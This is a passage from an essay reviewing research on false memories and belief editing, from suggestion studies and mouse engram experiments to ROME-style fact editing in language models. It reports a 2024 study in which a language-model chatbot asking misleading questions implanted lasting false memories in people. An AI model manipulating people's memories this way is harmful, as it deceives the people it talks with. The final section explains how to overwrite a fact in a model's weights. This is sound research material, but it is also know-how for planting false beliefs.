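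Seven of the 24 people claimed to remember all or part of the false event in the booklet, and six, or 25 percent, did so in both interviews. The scoring was loose, because a partial memory could include speculation about how the event might have happened. The seven people used an average of about 50 words to describe the false event, compared with 138 for the true ones. When the interviewer revealed the deception, 19 of the 24 picked out the false story.

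Picking out the false story doesn't prove that someone never believed it. One woman reasoned that it "had to be that mall one" because she knew that the family had been robbed and what had happened to two cats, but she said she still totally remembered walking around the dressing rooms without her mother. Another woman, Becca, whom the researchers filmed for a television programme, found the truth so hard to believe that she phoned both of her divorced parents to check.

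Loftus and Pickrell claimed only to have proved that suggestion could create such memories, not to have shown how common they were. In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 people, and published their analysis plan in advance. They excluded another 63 people whose relatives said they might really have got lost. They also tightened the scoring, so that a partial memory had to include some remembered element, not just speculation. A full memory meant substantially remembering the whole event.

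Two researchers scored every transcript independently, and a third settled their disagreements. By this method, the share of people with a full or partial memory of the false event was 15 percent in the booklet, 19 percent in the first interview and 35 percent in the second. Only 8 percent had a full memory.

Murphy and her colleagues also asked people directly whether they remembered the event, which Loftus and Pickrell had not done. Only 14 percent said yes. Another 52 percent said they didn't remember it but believed it had happened. Some of those who said they remembered had already reported a memory in the booklet, before being interviewed. Of the 105 people who had reported none at that stage, nine said at the end that they remembered getting lost.

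Even the 35 percent may include people who remembered very little. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, checked the transcripts that the Irish researchers had scored as false memories for six core details of the suggested story. On average, people explicitly recalled fewer than two. A fifth of those with "full" memories, and 58 percent of those with "partial" ones, didn't recall being lost at all. Some people may also have been remembering something real. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'*, a review of this research, reports that about 31 percent of the Irish sample described similar experiences of their own, including about half of those scored as having false memories. If one of them had once been lost on a beach, that memory could account for much of what she said about the mall, although she would still be wrong about where it happened.

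### Remembering a crime

Shaw and Porter (2015), in *Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime*, tried to make students remember crimes they had not committed. They recruited 60 Canadian undergraduates whose caregivers said that they had never been in trouble with the police. The researchers told half of the students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon, and that the police had become involved. They told the other half that they had experienced a non-criminal event, such as a dog attack.

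Each student had three interviews of about 40 minutes, a week apart. The interviewer always started with a real event to gain the student's trust. She then described the false one, naming the student's home town and a real friend who had supposedly been there. Nobody remembered it at first. The interviewer, who sat in front of shelves of books about memory, said that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough. She had the students picture the scene and asked them to practise every night at home. She left long silences, which students often filled with more details. If a student asked whether a detail was right, she hinted that she knew more from the caregiver but couldn't reveal it.

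Shaw and Porter counted a false memory only if it met six conditions. By the last interview, the student had to report details of the event, include the suggested place and friend, and give at least ten details of her own. She must not have recalled the event straight away or discussed the questionnaire with her caregivers. After learning the truth, she had to confirm, when asked, that she had believed the event really happened and that she had forgotten it.

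By this standard, 21 of the 30 students in the criminal condition, or 70 percent, had a false memory of committing a crime. They gave an average of about 72 details, including some about the police officers. But on a scale from one to seven, they rated their confidence in these memories at 2.9, compared with 5.3 for their real ones.

None of the six conditions clearly separates remembering from believing. A student who trusted her parents, thought she must have forgotten the assault and did her best to picture it could meet all six. Shaw and Porter acknowledged that they hadn't drawn this distinction. In a 2018 paper, three other memory researchers reported what happened when independent judges rescored the transcripts. Using Shaw and Porter's own rules, the judges also got 70 percent. Using two other sets of rules that separate memories from beliefs and mere images, they got 30 percent and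 26 percent. Ordinary readers tended to agree with the stricter rules. They were not at all confident that the student was remembering anything when they read reports that counted as memories only under Shaw and Porter's rules.

A rate of 26 percent is still high for a crime that never took place. It is similar to the rate in studies of false memories of getting lost in a shopping mall. People may be no harder to persuade about an assault than about getting lost, though a sample of thirty students is too small to be sure.

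### What the percentages count

Scoboria and colleagues tried to settle how often suggestion produces false memories by applying one set of rules to 423 transcripts from eight published experiments. The false events included a hot-air balloon ride and spilling a punch bowl at a wedding. A report counted as a false memory if the person at least moderately accepted that the event had happened, showed some mental imagery of it and added some detail that the experimenter hadn't supplied. It didn't count if the person ended by denying any memory of the event. By these rules, about 30 percent of people had a false memory, and another 23 percent accepted the event to some degree without remembering it.

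Brewin and Andrews reviewed a wider set of experiments and applied a stricter standard, under which a person has a full memory only if they recollect the event and are confident that the recollection is accurate. They estimated that 47 percent of participants had some experience of remembering the false event, but only 15 percent were likely to have had a full memory of it.

| Source | What counts | Rate |
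|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | the person says she remembers or believes it | 66% |
| Murphy and colleagues | researchers judge that she has a full or partial memory | 35% |
| Murphy and colleagues | the person says she remembers it | 14% |
| Murphy and colleagues | researchers judge that she has a full memory | 8% |
| Scoboria and colleagues | any acceptance, with or without a memory | 53% |
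| Scoboria and colleagues | a false memory of any strength | 30% |
| Scoboria and colleagues | one of the two strongest kinds of false memory | 22% |
| Brewin and Andrews | some recollective experience | 47% |
| Brewin and Andrews | a full memory | 15% |

Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, objected that the true figure is above 15 percent. They also argued that no experiment sets an upper limit, because false memories become richer and more common with each interview. The Irish results support them on this, since the rate the researchers scored more than doubled between the booklet and the second interview. Brewin and Andrews answered in *False Memories and Free Speech* that the strongest categories in the rescored transcripts came to only about 20 percent. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, and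 they now differ mostly over what to call a memory.

The rate of false memories in the rescored transcripts was higher, at 46 percent, in experiments that included personal details, asked people to imagine the event and used a written story without a doctored photograph. Photographs seemed to make suggestion slightly less effective, perhaps because they leave people less freedom to imagine the event in their own way. Participants were not randomly assigned to these combinations, so other differences between the experiments may explain part of the higher rate.

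The relevant figure depends on what a simulator wants. Scoboria and colleagues cite evidence that believing in an event can be enough to change what people do, even if they don't remember it. A director who only wants the astronomer to stop talking about missing stars could therefore settle for belief, and about half of people come to believe at least partly. Full deception would also require false memories, which are much less common.

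### Events that don't fit

People accept some suggestions far more readily than others. In 1997 the psychologist Kathy Pezdek and two colleagues suggested false childhood events to Catholic and Jewish students, including a religious ritual from each tradition. According to Brewin and Andrews, the rate of false memories was 22 percent for the more plausible ritual and 6 percent for the less plausible one. In a second experiment, 15 percent of people falsely remembered getting lost in a mall, but nobody remembered having an enema. A sibling interviewed each person in that experiment, which may have lowered both rates.

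This is roughly what belief holism would predict. Few adults remember much from the age of five, so a suggested memory of a short trip to a shop contradicts nothing they know. The same is true of telling the woman who grew up in an orphanage that she has a brother. But a Jewish student who tries to remember taking communion has to explain what he was doing in a Catholic church, and nothing he remembers of his upbringing explains it. Scoboria and colleagues also note that people rarely accept that an event happened if it clashes with their view of themselves.

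An experimenter can raise an event's plausibility before suggesting that it happened, so low plausibility isn't an absolute barrier. Telling people that enemas were common when they were children makes them think it more likely that they had one, though it doesn't by itself make them remember it. A simulator could likewise make an odd event seem ordinary before inserting a memory of it. But each step takes time, and some people will resist it.

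### Taking the memories back

False memories created by suggestion can also be reversed. In a 2021 study, Aileen Oeberst and colleagues enlisted students' parents to help suggest false events to the students over three interviews. By the third interview, 56 percent of those under heavy suggestion had false memories, as did 27 percent of those under light suggestion. A new interviewer then explained that a memory can come from family stories or photographs, and later that repeated interviews can create false memories. The rates fell to about 25 and 15 percent, roughly the same as in the first interview. The students' memories of real events were much less affected. A year later, after the researchers had fully explained the study to the students, only about 5 percent still had the false memories.

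The new interviewer never told the students which events were false, but after a general warning many of them separated the false memories from the real ones. The false memories must therefore still have differed in some way that these students could detect once they had a reason to look. In the Irish study, too, 85 percent of people picked out the false story as soon as they heard that there was one, and *Unringing the bell*, a follow-up with the same participants, reports that a full debriefing was successful.

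An inhabitant of a simulation might never be warned that her memories may be false. If the simulators control everyone she talks to, they can prevent anyone from telling her. But an inhabitant who worked out for herself that suggestion can create memories could warn others.

### Defending a choice one never made

Experimenters can mislead people about something they did only seconds ago. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

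People noticed the swap at once in only about 13 percent of these trials. Even counting everyone who later said something had seemed odd, they detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. When they missed the swap, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and sometimes gave reasons that could only apply to the new one. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson and his colleagues call this failure choice blindness. Most of the people who noticed nothing said afterwards that they would certainly notice a swap like that.

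Many of the preferences were probably weak, and the photograph in a person's hand is good evidence of what she picked. But the effect isn't limited to faces. In 2012 the same group gave people a survey on moral issues and, after people had answered, secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When people were asked to explain their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

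These people behaved rather like Dennett's patient when she invented details about her brother in Cleveland. The experimenter gave them one false fact, and they came up with reasons for it. A simulator who wanted to change someone's reasoning might only have to change her record of what she had already concluded, if she then defended the new conclusion herself.

### When a chatbot asks the questions

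Until recently every suggestion needed a human interviewer, and Shaw and Porter thought their interviewer, who was outgoing and trained in police techniques, might partly explain their high rate of false memories. In 2024 a group at the MIT Media Lab, working with Loftus, compared a language-model chatbot with other ways of asking misleading questions. They showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked them about it. For three of the four groups, the questions included five that assumed something false. One group answered a written survey, another talked to a chatbot with fixed lines, and the third talked to the language-model chatbot, which wrote its own replies and could confirm and expand on wrong answers. The fourth group was a control and received no misleading questions.

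The chatbot that composed its own replies produced over three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people on about 36 percent of the questions, and the number of false memories had not fallen a week later. In 2025 members of the same group found that people who saw photographs and then AI-edited versions of them later misremembered the originals. People shown short videos made from the edited pictures formed about twice as many false memories as people shown unedited pictures.

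Both experiments changed details of something people had just seen, rather than creating a whole event from childhood. They are therefore more relevant to Bostrom's director, who has to deal with an observation minutes or hours after somebody makes it. They also suggest that the effect does not depend on one interviewer's charm, so simulators could run the same conversation with a whole population at once.

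### Five tests of a suggested memory

An experimenter can choose the topic of a suggested memory, but the person fills in the rest. One Irish participant gave the elderly woman grey hair and a navy skirt, which nobody had suggested, while many others left out the main point of the story. The methods that work best leave people free to imagine, so insisting on exact content seems to make it harder to implant any memory at all.

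This freedom helps the suggestion fit with what a person already believes. Someone who makes up her own details will choose ones that suit her childhood, and people who defend a swapped photograph adjust their reasons without help. But the experiments rarely demand much adjustment. Whether she once got lost in a shop, for example, has almost no bearing on her other beliefs. The enema experiment suggests that people are less likely to accept an event that fits badly.

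Concealment is much better, at least until someone raises the possibility of a false memory. None of the 123 Irish participants guessed that the researchers were trying to implant a memory, and Shaw and Porter's students reported little suspicion. *Do False Memories Look Real?* (Shaw, 2020) showed observers videos of students describing one real and one implanted memory, and the observers identified the implanted ones no better than chance. But observers in the Irish study often believed in the event even when the participant neither remembered it nor believed in it, so they may have trusted whatever they read. Most participants could also identify the false story once they knew there was one.

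The memories can persist for weeks if nobody corrects them, and often become clearer. In a later choice blindness experiment, people defended reversed versions of their own political opinions, and their views were still somewhat changed a week afterwards. Nobody knows how long an uncorrected childhood memory would last, because researchers have an ethical duty to tell their participants the truth.

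The clearest problem with suggestion is that it is unreliable. Even at the 46 percent success rate of the most effective experiments on childhood memories, more than half of the people who had seen a gap in the stars would still remember it. The others would remember a sky without the gap, but each would have partly made up that memory, so their accounts would probably differ.

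## Changing memory and thought by acting on the brain

Someone who suggests a false memory can only talk and rely on the listener to imagine the rest, but neuroscientists and surgeons can act on the brain directly. Since 2012, neuroscientists have used light to make mice afraid of harmless places, and since the 1930s surgeons have used weak electric currents to make awake patients hear voices and see scenes that aren't there. These methods are closer to what Bostrom's director would do, because they change the brain without giving the subject any evidence, even fake evidence.

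### Finding the cells that hold a memory

An engram is the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in a brain, and that makes it possible to remember the experience later. The zoologist Richard Semon introduced the word in 1904. *Memory engrams* (Josselyn and Tonegawa, 2020) recounts how the psychologist Karl Lashley later spent more than 30 years removing pieces of rats' brains without finding an engram. Rats that lost more tissue remembered a maze less well, but which pieces he removed made no difference. Neuroscientists now look for individual engram cells, which are neurons that an experience activates and changes, and that become active again when something reminds the animal of that experience.

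Researchers can find neurons that have just been very active because a gene called c-fos switches on in them. Liu, Ramirez and colleagues (2012), in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear memory recall*, used this gene to make such neurons respond to light.

1. They took mice engineered so that c-fos activity also produces tTA, a protein that can turn on other genes.
2. They injected a virus into the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps an animal tell similar places apart. The virus carried a gene for channelrhodopsin-2, a protein that makes a neuron fire when blue light reaches it. This gene stays off until tTA turns it on.
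3. They fed the mice doxycycline, an antibiotic that blocks tTA, so that no cells became light-sensitive too early.
4. They stopped the doxycycline for two days and gave the mice electric shocks to the feet in a distinctive box. Neurons that were active during the shocks made the light-sensitive protein.
5. They restarted the doxycycline, put the mice in a different box and shone blue light into the dentate gyrus through an optical fibre.

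Mice freeze when they are frightened. These mice hardly froze in the second box with the light off, but froze about 15 percent of the time with it on. This rose to about 25 percent when the researchers stopped the drug for only one day, which labelled fewer irrelevant cells, and to about 35 percent when they lit both sides of the brain. By comparison, mice that return to a box where they received shocks typically freeze about 60 percent of the time.

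The light itself did not frighten the mice. It caused no fear in mice that had visited the first box without receiving shocks, or in mice whose labelled cells lacked the light-sensitive protein. It also caused no fear when the labelled cells came from a visit to a harmless box, even though those mice had received shocks somewhere else.

Researchers can also remove a memory. In a 2009 experiment that Josselyn and Tonegawa describe, Josselyn's group made a few neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, more likely to join the next engram. After the mice learned to fear a tone, the researchers killed only those neurons. The mice stopped freezing at the tone but could still learn a new fear, and killing a similar number of other neurons had no effect. This is perhaps the animal experiment closest to what the director wants to do to the astronomer.

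### Fear of the wrong box

A year after Liu and colleagues brought back a real memory, the same laboratory created a false one, as Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013) describe in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*. They labelled the cells that were active while mice explored one box, A. The next day they shocked the mice in another box, B, while using light to reactivate the cells for A. Afterwards the mice froze in A, where they had never been shocked, but not in an unfamiliar box, C.

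This first experiment used eight mice, with six controls that lacked the light-sensitive protein. In a second experiment, eleven mice that had already explored both A and C also became afraid only of A. Mice that received the shocks without the light did not become afraid of A. The false memory also affected where mice chose to go. Another eight mice, free to move between two chambers, tended to avoid the one whose cells had been active during the shocks.

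The real memory was weaker than normal, however. Back in box B, where the shocks had actually happened, the mice froze less than controls did. Josselyn and Tonegawa estimate that the false and real memories were each roughly half as strong as a normal one.

The method also failed in CA1, a neighbouring part of the hippocampus. The sets of cells activated by two different boxes overlap by about 30 percent in CA1, compared with about 1 percent in the dentate gyrus. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that CA1 also relies more on when cells fire than on which cells fire. Another group labelled active cells across the whole forebrain and got a hybrid memory instead. Its mice froze only when they were in box B and the researchers were artificially reactivating the cells for box A.

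These mice may not have remembered anything false. Someone who was once sick after eating prawns may feel ill when she smells them, without recalling the meal. Similarly, the mice may have felt afraid in box A without seeming to remember any shocks there. Their freezing shows that the light created an association, but mice cannot report what they remember.

### Turning a bad memory into a good one

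Redondo, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram*, changed whether a memory was pleasant or unpleasant. They labelled cells in male mice while the mice either received shocks or spent two hours with a female. They then put each mouse in a chamber where a light came on whenever the mouse entered one end. Mice whose cells were labelled during shocks tended to avoid that end, and mice whose cells were labelled while with a female tended to seek it out.

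The researchers then gave the fearful mice the opposite experience, reactivating their labelled cells for twelve minutes while each mouse was with two females. Two days later, these mice spent more time at the end where the light came on. The reverse procedure turned attraction into avoidance. Neither procedure worked when the labelled cells were in the amygdala rather than the dentate gyrus, so Redondo and colleagues concluded that each amygdala cell is probably wired to drive only fear or only reward, while cells in the dentate gyrus can become linked to either.

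Mice whose fear had become attraction also froze less when they returned to the actual box where they had received the shocks, even though they had not been back there in the meantime. A simulator might exploit this by leaving a physicist's memory of an anomaly intact but removing any interest in it, which would make the physicist unlikely to publish it.

### A memory with no experience behind it

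In all these experiments the mice had real shocks or real company. Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, removed those experiences too. They used acetophenone, a chemical that smells of cherry blossom and activates one kind of smell receptor. In engineered mice, they could use light to activate only the neurons with that receptor.

Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created* describes how the researchers did this in two steps. First they paired the light with a real shock, and the mice later avoided the real smell of acetophenone. Then they replaced the shock as well, by stimulating nerve pathways into the ventral tegmental area, a deep brain region involved in reward and aversion. Stimulating one pathway made the mice avoid acetophenone afterwards, and stimulating another attracted them to it. During training,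 these mice had never smelled acetophenone, and nothing good or bad had happened to them.

The effect was specific to that smell and appeared only if the two kinds of stimulation were paired during training. It also depended on activity in the same part of the amygdala that natural memories of this kind depend on. The approach also works in much simpler animals. In *Artificial Induction of Associative Olfactory Memory by Optogenetic and Thermogenetic Activation*, researchers used light to activate one type of smell neuron in fly larvae and heat to activate neurons that signal reward. The larvae were later more attracted to the smell that those smell neurons normally detect.

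The mice had learned that a smell was either bad or good. This is roughly like disliking the smell of a hospital without being able to say why. Such knowledge doesn't include an event, a time or a place.

### A song no bird had sung

A young male zebra finch learns to sing by memorising an adult's song and then practising for weeks until his own matches it. In 2019 Wenchan Zhao and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center gave young finches part of such a memory without any adult to copy. They used light to stimulate the connections between two brain areas involved in song learning. Birds that received longer pulses grew up singing longer syllables. The stimulation could override what a bird learned from other birds. When the researchers destroyed this pathway after a bird had memorised a song, the bird could still learn to sing it, so the memory seems to be stored elsewhere.

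This goes beyond a learned like or dislike, because the finches worked towards a target they had never heard. But the light determined only how long the syllables lasted, not their pitch or order. In a later study, *Disinhibition enables vocal repertoire expansion after a critical period*, researchers used light to silence inhibitory neurons in adult finches, which normally can't learn new syllables, while playing them a new song 200 times a day for four weeks. The finches learned some of the new syllables. Those birds heard the song, so the light only restored their ability to learn it.

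| Experiment | What the light stood in for | What it wrote or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | being back in the box | nothing new: it revived a real fear |
| Ramirez and colleagues | being in box A during the shocks | an association between box A and shocks |
| Redondo and colleagues | being reminded of a past experience | the value of a memory, from bad to good or the reverse |
| Vetere and colleagues | a smell, and a shock or reward | an association between the smell and something bad or good |
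| Zhao and colleagues | an adult's song | the duration of syllables |

Nobody has given an animal a memory of a sequence of events chosen by the experimenter, such as turning left at a particular corner and then meeting a particular rival. The experiment with box A is still encouraging for the director, because the researchers didn't have to know how a mouse's brain represents a box. The mouse had already formed the representation, and they only had to reactivate it at the right moment. The astronomer already has memories of hundreds of clear nights, so a simulator could try to link one of them to last night's date. That should be much easier than creating a memory of a clear night from nothing.

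### Reopening a stored memory

A new memory takes some hours to become stable, and during that time the brain has to make new proteins. Neuroscientists long assumed that the memory then stayed stable. In 2000 Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux trained rats to fear a tone. A day later they played the tone again and immediately injected the rats' amygdalas with anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production. The next day the rats froze much less at the tone. The drug had no such effect on rats that hadn't heard the tone again before the injection, or on rats injected six hours after hearing it.

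Nader and his colleagues concluded that recalling a memory makes it unstable again for a few hours, until the brain has stored it again, a process called reconsolidation. This could be very useful to someone who wants to change a memory without knowing where the brain keeps it, because a reminder would make that particular memory unstable.

The human experiments looked promising at first. In 2009 Merel Kindt and colleagues taught volunteers to expect a shock when they saw a picture of a spider. A day later, some of them took propranolol, a drug that blunts the effects of adrenaline, before seeing the picture again. The day after that, the picture no longer made their startle at a loud noise stronger. The treatment had removed their fear without changing their belief that a shock would follow. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues reported a similar result without a drug. They reminded people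 of a feared image, then showed it many times without a shock while the memory was unstable, and the fear did not come back.

Other attempts failed. Kindt's own group published an unsuccessful propranolol experiment in 2014. In 2020 a large preregistered replication of Schiller's experiment found no lasting reduction in fear, and a reanalysis of her original data suggested that the result had depended on which participants the researchers excluded. Trials with traumatised patients have also had mixed results. Alain Brunet and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who took propranolol before describing their trauma each week improved more than people who took a placebo, but three studies published by another group in 2015 found no effect on patients' bodily reactions to their memories.

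Defenders of reconsolidation can say that the reminders in the failed experiments did not make the memory unstable. This is plausible because animal studies suggest that a reminder works only if something about it is unexpected, and that old or strong memories are harder to make unstable. But researchers have no independent way to tell whether a person's memory has become unstable. If the only sign is that the treatment works, a failed treatment cannot count against the theory.

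The human result most relevant to the director came from a much harsher method. In 2014 Marijn Kroes and colleagues worked with about forty patients with severe depression, many of whom were receiving electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a seizure under anaesthetic. The patients learned two illustrated stories. A week later the researchers reminded them of one story just before the treatment. When tested a day afterwards, they remembered that story much worse than the other. The seizure affected much of the brain, but the reminder apparently determined which memory of an event was damaged. The method can't replace the damaged memory with a new one.

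### Lost memories that light can bring back

A memory that an animal no longer shows may still be in its brain. When researchers gave mice anisomycin right after shocking them in a box, the mice showed little fear of the box the next day. But the mice still froze when researchers shone light on the engram cells, even eight days after training. Josselyn and Tonegawa call such an engram "silent" because natural reminders can't activate it. According to *How Fear Memory is Updated*, a 2025 review, an engram can also become silent when the drug interferes with reconsolidation.

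Ordinary forgetting can also leave the engram behind. Mice, like people, forget most of their infancy. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), researchers labelled cells in mice that received shocks at 17 days old. By adulthood the mice no longer seemed to remember the shocks, but at 63 days old they froze when light activated those cells. A director who only blocked access to a memory would therefore leave more in the brain than the researchers who killed the engram cells did, and a later accident might revive what remained.

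*Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression* (2025) describes a finer method. Chemical marks on DNA, and on the proteins it winds around, help determine how active each gene is. The researchers adapted the gene-editing system CRISPR to change these marks only in engram cells, without changing the DNA sequence. They targeted the switch for *Arc*, a gene that helps neurons adjust their connections.

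Changing the marks was enough to alter how strongly mice showed a memory. This worked on both new memories and ones that had already become stable. The researchers could also reverse the change in the same animal, which suggests that the memory's content had survived. A simulator could use a method like this to change how strongly a memory is shown, but not what the memory is about.

### What electrodes evoke in people

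The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield kept patients with epilepsy awake during surgery to avoid damaging areas needed for speech or movement. The brain itself feels no pain, so he could stimulate its surface with an electrode and ask what they noticed. Some heard music or saw people they knew. One woman heard a mother calling her little boy, and thought it was something that had happened years ago.

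Penfield believed the current replayed a permanent record of the patient's past. However, in a 1963 paper with Phanor Perot, he reported such experiences in only 40 of the 520 patients whose temporal lobes he had stimulated. Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus later pointed out that some of these scenes looked more like dreams or reconstructions than recordings.

Jonathan Curot and colleagues reviewed eighty years of these reports in 2017 and added cases of their own. Well under one percent of stimulations brought back any memory. Most of the memories were vague, and many were of facts about the person's life or familiar things rather than events. Memories of particular events came only from stimulating the hippocampus. The current activates whatever cells are nearby, so no surgeon chose which memory a patient would have.

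The effects vary with the brain region. In 2020 Kieran Fox and colleagues published what 67 patients reported when doctors electrically stimulated 1,537 places on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Stimulation often had an effect in areas that handle sight, touch and movement, usually something simple such as a flash or a tingling hand. It had an effect much less often in areas further from the senses, which contribute to memory, planning and thinking about oneself, but those effects were more complex and differed more from one patient to another.

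An electrode excites many neurons at once, which could explain the pattern. Neurons that respond to neighbouring spots on the skin lie next to each other, so exciting a patch of them produces something like a touch. If neighbouring neurons contribute to quite different thoughts, exciting them together is more likely to produce confusion or nothing. The rarity of the effects is therefore only weak evidence that a more precise tool would also fail.

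### Memory prostheses

A group led by Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and Dong Song tried a more precise form of stimulation in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. While each patient memorised pictures, the researchers recorded the patient's neurons and built a mathematical model of how activity in one part of the hippocampus led to activity in the next. They then stimulated the second part with the pattern the model predicted for successful memorising. In 2018 they reported that this improved patients' memory by about 35 percent.

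This helped patients store whatever picture they were looking at. A 2024 study by the same group came closer to writing specific content. The researchers worked out an average pattern for each of several categories, such as animals or tools, and stimulated the hippocampus with these patterns while patients looked at pictures. Performance changed noticeably in about 22 percent of cases, sometimes for the worse. The researchers weren't trying to make patients remember pictures they hadn't seen, and no patient did.

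The researchers had to build each model from the patient's own recordings, since two people's hippocampal neurons don't correspond one to one. A category is also very coarse, and to replace a gap in the sky with the right stars, a simulator would need a pattern for those particular stars in that astronomer's brain.

### Changing a thought

Late in life, Penfield wrote that there was no place in the cortex where stimulation would make a patient believe or decide something. When his electrode made a patient's hand move, the patient would say that Penfield had moved it. The electrode seemed unable to change the patient's judgment about what was happening.

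Later surgeons found exceptions. In 1998 Itzhak Fried and colleagues made a sixteen-year-old girl laugh by stimulating part of her left frontal lobe. She felt amused, and each time she gave a different explanation, such as the picture she was looking at or the doctors standing around her. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the brains of seven patients, some of them in the parietal lobes, near the top and back of the brain. At low currents these patients felt a strong wish to move, for example to lift an arm or to speak. At higher currents they believed they had done so, although their muscles had not moved. When the researchers stimulated the other patients in the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, those patients moved but denied it.

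This comes close to inserting a false belief, which Penfield thought impossible. But the belief was about the patient's own body at that moment, and the brain has specialised areas that keep track of the body. No comparable area is known for the belief that a patch of sky was full of stars last night. The patients could also easily check the belief by looking at their arms.

Researchers have started to influence something closer to reasoning in animals. *Hippocampal engrams configure prefrontal context representations to guide flexible decisions* (Julian, Kaminsky and colleagues, preprint, July 2026) reports an experiment on mice that had learned to apply different rules in different contexts. Using light to reactivate the hippocampal engram for one context made the mice apply that context's rule, rather than make one fixed movement. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, which helps to control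 decisions, also came to resemble its usual activity in that context. The mice had learned the rules by ordinary training, so the light selected a way of deciding that they already had.

A person has far more rules to choose from. An astronomer who sees a gap in the stars could apply the rule that surprising observations deserve a second look, or the rule that they usually come from a faulty instrument. Both rules are reasonable, and she uses both regularly. If a simulator could steer her to the second rule, she would dismiss the gap without believing anything new about the sky. This would change her reasoning, and would probably be easier than making her accept a bad argument.

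### How these edits do on the five tests

The memory edits in mice were quite specific, since the animals feared the intended box or smell and not the alternatives. But researchers tested only a few alternatives, and the false memory weakened the true one. New neurons also keep growing in an adult mouse's dentate gyrus. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, a 2026 review, cites evidence that these neurons gradually make engrams less specific, so the animal comes to fear similar places too. A precise edit might therefore become imprecise after some weeks.

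The experiments provide little evidence about how well an edit would fit with the rest of a mind. A mouse has no diary, colleagues or theory of why a box should be dangerous, so a false fear has almost nothing to conflict with. The propranolol result suggests that conflict is a risk in people, because the fear disappeared while the expectation of a shock remained. Someone who noticed this about herself might wonder why she was so calm.

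How well brain stimulation can be concealed depends on what the electrode affects. Penfield's patients knew at once that they had not moved their own hands, and they didn't confuse the voices they heard with voices in the operating room. The girl who laughed was fooled, and she gave her own explanations for laughing, as people do when they defend a photograph they didn't choose. All these patients knew that a surgeon was stimulating their brains, so doubt came more easily to them than it would to an unsuspecting person.

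It is hard to judge how long these changes last. In Liu and colleagues' mice, the light-sensitive protein was gone by 30 days, so the researchers could no longer use light to bring back the memory, though the memory itself may have remained. The finches kept their implanted syllable lengths while they practised. The false beliefs that Desmurget produced depended on the current.

These methods work more reliably in mice than in people. Nobody can yet make a chosen memory appear in a human patient. In mice, Redondo and colleagues had to exclude only 22 of 319 animals because the virus had not worked well enough in the right place. But most of the mouse experiments compare the averages of small groups, so they don't show that every treated animal acquired the memory.

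### What better tools would not change

Many of these difficulties come from the equipment. The light makes all the labelled cells fire together at a fixed rate, which is not how they fire naturally. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, published in 2022, notes that 20 pulses a second works in the dentate gyrus, while 4 a second is more effective in CA1 and the prefrontal cortex. The same study found parts of one fear memory's engram in many regions, but a single fibre reaches only one. People are also not genetically engineered, as Scientific American observes, and few would agree to have viruses and optical fibres put into their brains. These limits would not apply to someone who ran a computed brain and could set any value in it at any time.

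Such a simulator would still have to know which changes to make. Vetere and colleagues could implant the memory of a smell because the receptor for acetophenone is the same in every mouse, so they knew which neurons to activate. There is no such inherited receptor for a constellation. How the astronomer's brain represents one depends on what she has learned, so the simulator would have to work it out from records of her brain as she looked at the sky. He might also make copies of her, try a different edit on each and keep the one that behaved as he wanted. This would be slow and, if the copies have experiences, cruel, but it doesn't seem impossible.

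Precise tools also can't separate memories that share the same connections, which was the point of Schechtman's engineering argument. A simulator could compensate by adjusting other connections, but he would then have to work out the side effects of those adjustments, and so on through the roughly hundred trillion connections in a human brain.

An engram also does not contain the whole memory, because the astronomer will reconstruct last night each time she thinks of it. If she learns next month that a dust cloud was drifting across that part of the sky, she may begin to remember a few stars as dim or missing. To control what she remembers then, the simulator would have to predict what she will learn or keep editing her memory.

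## Editing beliefs in artificial neural networks

Anyone who runs a language model, the kind of artificial neural network behind chatbots, has nearly all the powers that someone running a simulation would have over a mind inside it. The model is a computation, so its operator can read or overwrite every number in it and try a thousand different edits on identical copies. If some beliefs are still hard to edit, the reason can't be a lack of access to the model.

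A language model's weights are numbers that hold what it learned in training, and they stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Its activations are numbers that change with each word it processes, much as the activity of neurons changes from moment to moment. The evidence in this section doesn't depend on language models being conscious. Here, a model "believes" a claim if it reliably tends to answer and reason as if the claim were true.

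### Rewriting one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes a single fact in a model's weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to another kind of network, gives the example of making a model say that Emmanuel Macron is the President of England.

ROME treats one block of weights, W, as a memory that turns keys into values. The key k\* is the pattern of activations that stands for Macron, and the value is the pattern that leads the model to say "France". ROME finds a new value v\* that leads to "England", and adds a small correction Δ to the weights so that

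(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*.

A rank-one correction can change the output in only one direction, and it has the largest effect for keys that resemble Macron's. Editing a network this way is about as close as anyone has come to writing one sentence into a brain, as Dennett's surgeon does.

The edits are very narrow. A model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

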